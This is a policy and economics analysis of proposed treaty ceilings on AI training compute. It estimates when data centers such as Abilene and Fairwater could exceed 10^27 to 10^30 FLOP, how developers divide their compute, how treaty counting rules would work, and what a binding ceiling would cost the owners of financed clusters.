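H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed, so they overstate a Rubin site's 16-bit speed by more than a factor of two. If Fairwater's nine later buildings hold Rubin chips, the finished campus would need about 153 days of 16-bit training to pass 10^28 FLOP. Halving its 8-bit speed, which works for Abilene, would give only 86 days. Training in 8-bit would take 43 days and needs no conversion.

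Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, projected that Fairwater Wisconsin could do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month at 16-bit precision by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice Aguirre's estimate, that is 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP a month, and the site would pass 10^28 in a little over two months. But with Rubin chips in the later buildings, the finished campus would need nearly 70 percent utilization to match this at 16-bit, and Epoch AI's database of notable models shows rates between 17 and 55 percent. Lee's figure is therefore too high for 16-bit training, though it is plausible for 8-bit.

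### Which ceilings the sites can reach

The table gives the time each site would need if it trained one model on all its chips at 30 percent utilization. The first figure in each cell is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second is for 8-bit. The last column gives the date from which a single site could pass the ceiling within 100 days.

| Ceiling | Abilene, Nov 2026 | Colossus 2, Feb 2027 | Fairwater Wisconsin, May 2028 | Ten linked gigawatts | First single site able to pass it in 100 days |
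|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 38 / 19 days | 21 / 11 days | 15 / 4 days | 4 / 2 days | Dec 2025 / Feb 2025 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 383 / 191 days | 214 / 107 days | 153 / 43 days | 39 / 19 days | none projected / Nov 2027 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 10 / 5 years | 6 / 3 years | 4.2 / 1.2 years | 386 / 193 days | none projected |
| 10^30 FLOP | 105 / 52 years | 59 / 29 years | 42 / 12 years | 11 / 5 years | none projected |

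To spend 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a site needs about 195,000 H100-equivalents if it trains in 8-bit, or 390,000 if it trains in 16-bit on chips that run at half the speed in that format. According to Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites, Colossus 1, the older SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, passed the lower threshold in February 2025, and New Carlisle passed the higher one that December. So when Aguirre proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in 2025, one data center could already have exceeded it with about three months of 8-bit training.

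A ceiling of 10^28 requires ten times as many chips. In 8-bit, the first site able to exceed it should be QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, which Epoch AI projected in mid-2026 would reach that scale in November 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a cut in the site's expected capacity on 30 October, from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million, which is still more than the 1.95 million needed. If Cedar Rapids is delayed, the next site would be Hyperion in January 2028, with a projected 4.14 million. In the same mid-2026 projections, Google's Goodnight campus barely exceeded the threshold in October 2027, but reductions in its building plan make that date doubtful. In 16-bit, neither Hyperion nor Fairwater could pass 10^28 in 100 days if most of their chips are Rubins.

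One site would need 19.5 million H100-equivalents to pass 10^29 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training. At Hyperion's expected computing capacity per gigawatt, the site would need nearly 8 gigawatts, not counting cooling, which is more than three times the power of the largest campus in the database. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that even 5 gigawatts at one site would "take some work". Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued beyond Hyperion, a site large enough for 10^29 FLOP would open around spring 2029. This projection is weak evidence, because the trend covers only two years of construction and nobody has started to build a campus of that size.

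On the same trend, a tenfold increase takes about 23 months, so raising a ceiling tenfold adds roughly two years before a single site can reach it. The record for power at one site doubles only every ten months, according to Epoch AI, so part of the increase comes from chips that do more work per watt. A freeze on campus size would therefore slow the growth in possible run sizes but not end it, because owners could replace old chips with faster ones.

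### How far the assumptions move the answer

Utilization is the largest uncertainty unrelated to hardware. Abilene would take 68 days to reach 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit at 17 percent utilization, the low end of the range in Epoch AI's database, and 21 days at 55 percent, the high end. Utilization also tends to fall when a developer switches to a faster number format, because the chips do arithmetic faster but memory and network connections don't speed up. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit may therefore cut the time by less than half.

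Run length matters most for ceilings set just above what a site can do in 100 days. In a full year of 16-bit training at 30 percent utilization, Abilene would reach 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP, just under a ceiling of 10^28. A two-year run would go well above it. Few developers would wait that long, since the model may be obsolete by the time it is ready, but a ceiling also has to limit those who would.

A training run may also get only part of a site, since Epoch AI cautions that a data center can run many workloads at once or serve several users. With half of Abilene's chips, a developer would need 77 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision and more than two years to reach 10^28. Breakdowns and maintenance also reduce the available computing power. Average power consumption at the sites in the database is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which Epoch AI attributes to idle time and maintenance.

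These effects multiply. A developer that has half of Abilene, trains in 16-bit and achieves 17 percent utilization would pass 10^27 after 135 days and 10^28 after 3.7 years. With the whole site, 8-bit arithmetic and 55 percent utilization, it would pass 10^27 in ten days and 10^28 in 104. A gigawatt site can therefore exceed 10^27 under nearly any assumption, but whether it can exceed 10^28 depends on choices that outsiders can't observe.

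Newer chips widen the speed gap between number formats. Nvidia puts its 40,000-chip Rubin plant at 100 megawatts, about an eighth of Abilene's IT power. At 30 percent utilization, the plant would take 241 days to perform 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and 55 days in 8-bit. Nvidia also lists a 4-bit training speed twice as fast again, which would cut the time to 28 days. These are a vendor's figures for an ideal plant, and frontier developers may not be able to train well in 4-bit. Still, they suggest that by 2028 a data center far below gigawatt scale could pass 10^27 in an ordinary run. Even in 4-bit, a single site couldn't reach 10^29 in an ordinary run, since the nine later buildings at Fairwater would need about 268 days if they hold Rubin chips.

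The effective ceiling also depends on how a treaty counts operations in different formats. If it counts every operation equally, a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit reaches the ceiling sooner but gains no extra operations. If it weights operations by their length in bits, an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, and the developer can perform twice as many before reaching the limit. Under the weighted rule, Blackwell chips would take the same number of days to reach the limit in either format. Rubin chips would reach it sooner in 8-bit, because they do over four times as many operations in 8-bit as in 16-bit and each would count as half. Epoch AI's researchers believe that most frontier runs already use 8-bit, so the weighted rule would in practice nearly double the ceiling. Counting every operation equally is stricter and leaves less room for dispute.

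### One model across several sites

All the single-site dates assume that a developer trains a model in one place. The usual way to train across several sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. At each training step, the developer divides a batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing capacity, and each site calculates how its share should change the model's parameters. The sites exchange and combine these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the same update to every copy. Only the gradients have to cross the long-distance cables.

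Chips that sit idle during the exchange waste time, so the method depends on keeping the exchange short relative to the calculation. Epoch AI examined this for its 23 sites, using a hypothetical model of 72 trillion parameters trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text). With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training would take 1.8 million steps, so a 100-day run would allow 4.8 seconds per step.

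At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total about 1.1 petabits. A 6-petabit-per-second link transmits them in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The exchange therefore takes less than 5 percent as long as the calculation. Even if all the chips were idle during the exchanges, the run would last at most five days longer.

Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. That would add less than 0.2 percent to the cost of the racks, about $150 billion, and the buildings, about $90 billion.

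The batch size is the least certain number in this calculation. Developers gain little from enlarging a batch beyond a certain point, and Epoch AI extrapolated that point from published experiments with much smaller training sets. DeepSeek-V3, the example it gives, trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the hypothetical model also needed batches that small, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds could lengthen the run by about 80 percent. More fiber would shorten the exchange, but the travel time of light limits it to a minimum of about 25 milliseconds, or 9 percent of such a step. Developers can also overlap part of the exchange with the computation. Distance might therefore add more than five days to the run, though probably not enough to rule the method out for a company that has run out of power at one site.

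Training has already been split across buildings and data centers on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, spans three states (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*). Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a dedicated high-capacity network between Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta. By Epoch AI's figures, the two campuses should now have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents combined, more than Abilene.

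Abilene and the two Fairwater campuses, which OpenAI uses or probably uses, together have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Linked as one cluster, they could pass the 10^28 FLOP ceiling in 88 days of 8-bit training, a year before any single site should be able to. That would require a connection between Oracle's campus and Microsoft's network, which neither company is known to have built.

Companies have reasons to prefer one large campus. Long links can fail, software for training across sites is harder to write, and fiber across several states needs many permits. A future training method might also need more communication than distant sites can handle. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to concentrate their chips while they can find the power, and to spread them out mainly for clusters above ten gigawatts. Other stages of training may spread across sites sooner. Developers use a growing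 share of compute to have models generate practice answers or synthetic training text, which separate sites can do with little communication.

A treaty limit on the FLOP performed at each site would miss a training run split across many sites. In the 23-site network, the largest site would contribute less than 4 × 10^27 FLOP to a run of 5 × 10^28. Every operator could truthfully report staying under 10^28, even though training the finished model took five times that much. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the same kind of task splitting, but with small jobs instead of whole campuses.

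### The speed limits

Abilene peaks at about 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, ten times the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold at which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose oversight of a cluster. In 8-bit arithmetic, its peak is twenty times that threshold. One of its eight buildings alone exceeds the threshold in either format.

A hard limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on a cluster's peak speed would make a training ceiling of 10^27 FLOP almost redundant, because a cluster at that limit would take 386 days to reach the ceiling at 30 percent utilization. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies only to inference, so it would not have this effect.

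The amount of hardware a speed limit allows also depends on which number format is used to measure speed. If the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s recorded for *A Narrow Path* applies to clusters, it would allow about 28 Blackwell racks at their 8-bit speed, or 56 at their 16-bit speed. Abilene has about 5,600. The format matters more for Rubin chips. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 25,000 of them at their 16-bit speed, 5,700 at their 8-bit speed, and 2,900 at their 4-bit training speed.

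Linked sites are also a problem for limits on cluster speed. Ten clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s each, joined by fiber, would match Abilene in 16-bit training, and about 200 such clusters, each drawing about 50 megawatts, would match the ten-gigawatt network in 8-bit. Epoch AI thinks that using more than a thousand sites would require different methods for handling bandwidth and delays, and would bring little benefit "except perhaps for concealing them". A limit on cluster speed would therefore need to define a cluster to include the cables between buildings. Otherwise, owners could comply by redrawing their clusters' boundaries.

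## How much of that capacity firms plan to spend on one model

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at Abilene. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this was the company's largest training run so far and used about a quarter as many chips as the finished campus will hold. Whether a compute ceiling limits training depends on how much of its capacity a firm gives to one model, as well as on the size of its sites.

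### How developers divide their compute

A final training run, the computation that produces a released model, usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers also spend compute on experiments, generating synthetic training text, models they never release, and inference for users.

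Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu (2026) made the same calculation in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending to sell shares. Final runs accounted for 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million.

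These are shares of spending, and the final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between them. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs accounted for about 18 percent of the FLOP.

Anthropic's figures are newer but less detailed. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's S-1 that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion to serve customers and at most another $640 million to provide free access to Claude. The remainder, at least $5.93 billion or 66 percent, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, compared with at least 52 percent a year earlier. Anthropic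 told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it was giving most of its capacity to R&D even though it could have sold more of that capacity.

That breakdown doesn't separate final runs from experiments, so the compute used in final runs can only be estimated roughly. Denain and Wu assume that a chip with the 16-bit speed of an H100 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 30 percent utilization, 10^27 FLOP then costs between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion in 16-bit arithmetic and about half as much in 8-bit. If Anthropic's final runs took 10 to 23 percent of its R&D compute, roughly the range across the other three companies, it bought between 4 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP of 8-bit training in six months, perhaps spread over several models. The true figure could be higher, since Anthropic also uses Google and Amazon chips that may cost less per operation.

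### Smaller runs in 2025, larger ones in 2026

Developers don't make every new model larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models each took roughly a hundred times the compute of their predecessor, a pattern that would have put GPT-5's pretraining at 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, a large model that had disappointed its users. OpenAI's researchers had found more efficient ways to improve a model after pretraining, and the company was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a 10^27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000 GPUs. It would probably have tied up half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them for inference and experiments.

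Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's statements about Astra support the prediction. "Largest-ever" might refer to the number of chips rather than the total FLOP, but each Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the run would have to be unusually short to use less compute than GPT-4.5's.

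Other evidence from 2026 suggests that developers have returned to large pretraining runs. In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* described Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud as a new class of larger models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence* showing how well the company's successive models predict text they have not seen. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onward.

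Pachocki attributes the improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but he doesn't say how much each contributed. Better algorithms can improve a model's predictions without a larger run, so the chart can't be converted into FLOP. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, suspects that the chart's shape is partly an artifact of measurement.

### The size of Astra's run

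OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure for Astra, but the chip count allows an estimate. 100,000 Blackwell chips running for 100 days at 30 percent utilization perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or 6.5 × 10^26 in 16-bit. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave about the same number of chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) calls them server racks at one point, which must be a mistake, because the entire Abilene site has only about 5,600 racks.

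The length of the run and the number format are unknown. In 8-bit, the chips would pass 10^27 FLOP after 77 days. Reinforcement learning lowers the estimate because much of that stage is spent generating answers, which uses a smaller share of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If OpenAI spent half of the 100 days on reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the 8-bit total would fall to 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

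So Astra's total is probably within a factor of two of 10^27, above or below. If the old pattern of hundredfold steps had held, GPT-5 would have been at that level and GPT-6 at 10^29. Developers are still scaling up, but much more slowly than the early GPT models suggested.

### The next runs

According to PC Gamer, OpenAI already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. That is roughly Abilene's full capacity, enough for 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit pretraining. This is a high estimate for the next run because it assumes OpenAI will use all the chips for one model, which no one has reported.

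OpenAI also said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. The hold ended six days before Astra's release, so the run was presumably for a later model. OpenAI has given no FLOP figure for the run. For illustration, the six Abilene buildings that Oracle had delivered by early September would perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic at 10 percent utilization. A run of that size would put its model above 10^27 FLOP even if the treaty did not count pretraining compute.

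Anthropic has a provisional date for its next large run but has not published the run's size. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the start moved from November to January and that smaller research projects are continuing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he will extend the delay if the safety work falls short.

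There is no sign that the delay will make the run smaller. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If Anthropic gave the new model a quarter of New Carlisle's computing capacity, much as OpenAI gave Astra a quarter of Abilene's, 100 days of 8-bit training would use just over 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has contracts for far more capacity than that, so a larger run is plausible.

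An older extrapolation suggests much larger runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends continued. Over 100 days at 30 percent utilization, those chips would perform about 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit or 1.3 × 10^28 in 8-bit. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would stop the run within 16 days in either format. A ceiling of 10^28 would stop the 8-bit run after 78 days but let the 16-bit run finish.

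A run on 2.5 million H100-equivalents now seems unlikely by November 2027. Astra used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, a tenth of that number. No single site is projected to have 2.5 million until Hyperion opens in January 2028. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the whole company had about 1.7 million, presumably H100-equivalents.

That stock also limits how much compute OpenAI can use to train one model. Running all year at 30 percent utilization in 8-bit, 1.7 million H100-equivalents would perform 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP. If two thirds of that went to R&D, as at Anthropic, a single run of 10^28 FLOP would take nearly half of the year's R&D compute. In 2024, all of OpenAI's final training runs together took a tenth of its R&D compute spending. To fit in such a large run, the company would have to run far fewer experiments or acquire many more chips. It is acquiring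 more chips, and Epoch AI reports that it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. SpaceXAI, by contrast, is renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which leaves less for its own models.

### What the treaty counts

All these estimates cover final runs, but a treaty could count less or more compute than that. Suppose the ceiling is 10^28 FLOP and a developer pretrains a new model on all of Abilene for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic, then runs reinforcement learning there for another 100 days at 10 percent utilization. An earlier model writes some of the training text. The developer also distills a larger parent model, which means training the new model to imitate the parent's answers. The parent model took 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train and was never released. The amounts for the synthetic text and the parent model are invented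 for the example.

| Included in the count | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.2 × 10^27 | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.7 × 10^27 | 6.9 × 10^27 |
| Generating synthetic text | 0.9 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| Training the parent model | 3.0 × 10^27 | 10.8 × 10^27 |

The developer's plan is about 30 percent below the ceiling if the treaty counts only the final run, but illegal if it also counts both the synthetic text and the parent model, as Aguirre proposes. Pretraining alone is less than half of the full total, and a limit that counted only pretraining would be easy to evade because developers could move work into later stages. Pachocki notes that algorithmic progress can already blur the distinction between the stages of training.

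Reinforcement learning needs its own counting rule because so much of its computation goes into generating practice answers. Counting only the operations that change the model's parameters would miss most of that computation. Models can also help train another model by judging its work. Axios reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. A treaty would have to specify whether to count the computation those supervisors perform, and whether to count the computation used to train them.

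If the count includes a model's entire ancestry, a fixed ceiling would also become tighter with each generation, even for a developer that had stopped scaling up. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^27 FLOP on each new model and trains each one partly on the output of the last. The fifth model's total would reach 10^28 FLOP, and the sixth would be illegal.

The rule could also catch small developers that train on the outputs of other companies' models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Under a strict reading of Aguirre's definition, the compute behind Claude would count toward the total for MiniMax's models. That total might then exceed 10^27 FLOP, although MiniMax spent only $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. MiniMax also couldn't calculate the total, because Anthropic doesn't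 publish Claude's compute.

Aguirre's definition excludes discarded experiments, which would add the most compute if a treaty counted them. GPT-5's final run, for example, was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute was likely higher, since OpenAI's R&D compute budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Which ceilings would stop planned runs

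These grades count a model's final run, including reinforcement learning, and weight every operation equally.

| Ceiling | Effect on developers' plans | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | already binding | high |
| 10^28 FLOP | likely to bind runs planned for 2028, but probably not the next ones | moderate on the effect, low on the date |
| 10^29 FLOP | beyond planned runs through 2028 | high |
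| 10^30 FLOP | beyond planned runs through 2029 | very high |

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would bind even if Astra were slightly below it. OpenAI would have to build Astra's successors with no more compute than Astra, while acquiring several times as many chips. Anthropic's delayed run would probably exceed the ceiling as well. These projections are uncertain mainly because no developer has published the FLOP of a planned run, and because GPT-5, a recent flagship model, used less compute than its predecessor. But the leading developers would all stay below 10^27 only if they all chose to use less compute at once. The odds that Astra has already passed 10^27 are close to even, and better than even if the count includes synthetic data and parent models.

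The grade for 10^28 FLOP depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. If Astra took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and the largest runs keep growing 4.5 times a year, the fourteen-year average, one will reach 10^28 around January 2028. Around the same time, the first single sites should be able to complete a run of that size in 100 days of 8-bit training. If Astra took half as much compute, the date moves to mid-2028. In the worked example, adding synthetic text and the parent model raises the total by more than half, which would bring the date forward by about four months. A chip shortage or stronger demand for inference could delay it by much more.

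No developer is known to be preparing a run of 10^29 FLOP. Such a run would cost between $70 billion and $140 billion in 8-bit precision at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. Even if newer chips halved that cost, the run would take most or all of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. If the largest run grows 4.5 times a year from Astra, it would reach 10^29 FLOP around the middle of 2029 and 10^30 in early 2031. Every site in the table of main sites is due to be finished before that second date, so a ceiling of 10^30 would affect only data centers that nobody has started to build.

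## What a binding ceiling would do to the value of financed clusters

A training ceiling would leave data centers running. If a treaty banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP, OpenAI could still use the Abilene data center to serve customers, run experiments and train smaller models. The companies behind a cluster would lose only the difference between what the banned runs would have been worth and what the same chips could earn from other work.

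### The direct loss

For a single cluster, three quantities determine the size of that gap:

direct loss = s × (1 − r) × V

V is the value of the cluster, s is the share of its capacity that the user had set aside for runs above the ceiling, and r is the share of its value that this capacity keeps in its next-best use. The table gives two illustrative cases for Abilene. Both set V at $31.2 billion, Epoch AI's figure for the campus's capital cost, and use assumed values for s and r.

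| | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| s, share meant for runs above the ceiling | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| r, share of value kept | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Direct loss | $1.9 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Loss as a share of V | 6 percent | 42 percent |

The best measure of s is chip time, because a run uses only part of a campus for part of a year. If Astra's training occupied a quarter of Abilene's chips for 100 days, it used 7 percent of the finished campus's annual chip time. One 100-day run on every chip would use 27 percent, close to the mild case, and two would use 55 percent, close to the severe one. Since final training runs accounted for only 10 to 23 percent of research compute spending at the three developers with known figures, the severe case fits a site that a developer uses mainly for training while serving customers from other sites.

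Current evidence suggests that r is high. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Demand exceeded supply, so moving chips from training to inference would probably have raised its income immediately. But an additional dollar spent on inference would bring in less than the average dollar, and developers keep training because they expect a better model to earn more later. They must therefore believe that r is below 1 over the life of the chips.

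Unlike OpenAI, Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. It can charge the same rent whether its customer uses them to train models or to serve them, so its own r depends on the market price of computing capacity.

The level of the ceiling affects s more than anything else does. Abilene would need 191 days of 8-bit training to pass 10^28 FLOP, so a ceiling at that level would block few if any runs planned for that campus alone, and the direct loss would be near zero. The only other loss would be the option to train above the ceiling later. If there were a one-in-five chance that OpenAI would someday want 30 percent of the campus for such runs, the expected s would be 0.06, and with r at 0.8 the loss would be about $0.4 billion.

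V also shrinks over time. Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that AI chips keep working for many years but lose value as newer, faster and cheaper ones arrive, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* (2025). Suppose chips make up 80 percent of Abilene's cost and lose their value evenly over five years, while the buildings keep theirs. After two years, the campus would be worth about $21 billion, and a ceiling that took effect then would cause a smaller direct loss of $1.3 billion in the mild case and $8.9 billion in the severe one.

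The same percentages, applied to the $461 billion completed cost of the eight largest sites, give $28 billion and $194 billion. Applied to the capacity already running, which cost about $132 billion, they give $8 billion and $55 billion. The totals for completed sites are too high as forecasts, because owners who saw a ceiling coming could cancel some undelivered chips.

### When every owner turns to inference

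The formula treats one cluster in isolation, but a ceiling would apply to all of them at once. Every owner would have the same spare capacity and offer it to the same customers, so rents would fall for all chips, including those never used to train a large model.

The size of the fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers increase their purchases when the price drops by one percent. If every cluster moves a share s of its capacity into other uses, the supply for those uses grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). With a constant elasticity e, rents change as follows:

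new rent ÷ old rent = (1 − s)^(1/e)

In the mild case, supply grows by 43 percent. If e is 2, rents fall 16 percent, and the 70 percent of Abilene that OpenAI already meant for other work loses about $3.6 billion in value. Adding the direct loss brings the total to $5.4 billion. In the severe case, supply grows by 150 percent. If e is 1, customers spend the same total however much capacity they get, so rents fall 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent of the campus then loses $7.5 billion, bringing the total loss to $20.6 billion, two thirds of what the campus cost.

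These calculations assume constant demand, but demand has been growing very fast. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 45 percent in the third. If demand for computing capacity grew at only the third-quarter rate, it would absorb the extra supply in about one quarter in the mild case and two and a half quarters in the severe case. However, revenue is an imperfect measure of demand for chips, and most of the industries Anthropic sells to could not sustain growth that fast for long.

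Evidence on the elasticity is weak. Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak show the price of AI text processing falling 97 percent from the end of 2024. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the firm, said that even a 90 percent price cut would not shrink total spending while usage kept growing at its current pace. This would reassure owners if low prices had caused the growth, but the models also became much better over the same period, and a ceiling would slow that improvement. The price of processing text also doesn't translate directly into rent per chip, since more efficient models let one chip process more text.

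### Revenue that depends on better models

A developer's shareholders have revenue from new models at stake, as well as the value of its clusters. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company told investors in its draft prospectus that new releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive.

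Anthropic forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that the valuation it sought rested partly on that forecast. If a ceiling reduced that revenue by a sixth, Anthropic would lose about $32 billion, more than the entire cost of Abilene. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. A one percent fall from that value would cost shareholders $15 billion, more than the direct loss at Abilene even in the severe case.

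New models need not be larger, however. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency. Developers could keep releasing improved models under a fixed ceiling as long as their algorithms kept improving.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and the largest training runs grow 4.5 times a year, effective training compute grows about 13.5 times a year. Under a binding ceiling, only the threefold gain would continue. On the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use to relate compute to performance, improvement would continue at roughly 42 percent of its former pace. The true figure could be lower, since researchers may need large runs to discover and test better algorithms, or higher, if developers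 put the freed chips into research.

The second possibility matters particularly for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the business, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A limit on the FLOP used to train one model would slow this plan without forbidding it, because the models that do the research could be below the ceiling.

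### How a shared ceiling could help the companies it binds

Developers spend part of their training budgets just to keep up with each other. A company that skipped a round of training spending alone would fall behind, but all of them might be better off if every one skipped it. Anthropic's prospectus describes the risk of its safety measures as slower progress relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints. A ceiling that applied to every developer would remove much of that relative loss.

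A ceiling could raise a developer's profit by letting it replace its models less often. Suppose each model costs $3 billion to create and earns $1 billion a month after serving costs. If competition forces the developer to replace its model every six months, it earns $12 billion a year, spends $6 billion and keeps $6 billion. If a ceiling slows replacement to once a year, it keeps $9 billion. But the gain disappears if monthly earnings fall by a quarter, whether because customers buy less of an aging model or because rivals undercut it.

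Price competition makes such a fall likely. Yeni Şafak cites Epoch AI's finding that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. If the leading companies could no longer move ahead by training larger models, followers would have a fixed target. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, an 8-bit run of 10^27 FLOP costs between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion, which a well-funded newcomer can afford. A run of 10^28 FLOP would cost ten times as much, so a ceiling at that level would protect the leaders better.

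Other rules could protect them too. Amodei wants Congress to require testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods, and the blog Tech Trenches argues that a large, newly listed company can bear the costs of these more easily than a laboratory trying to catch up. That argument would apply to a compute ceiling only if the treaty imposed similar duties on developers below the limit.

The largest technology companies could gain more reliably than the AI developers, because they have other businesses. Cutting a tenth of the capital spending that the four largest spenders planned for 2026 would save them about $72 billion a year. They could not cut everything, since much of the equipment serves customers, but a ceiling would make the next, larger generation of training clusters pointless. Nvidia and other equipment makers would lose orders as their customers cut spending. With fewer new chips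 ordered, existing chips would become obsolete more slowly, which would partly compensate the owners of present clusters for lower rents.

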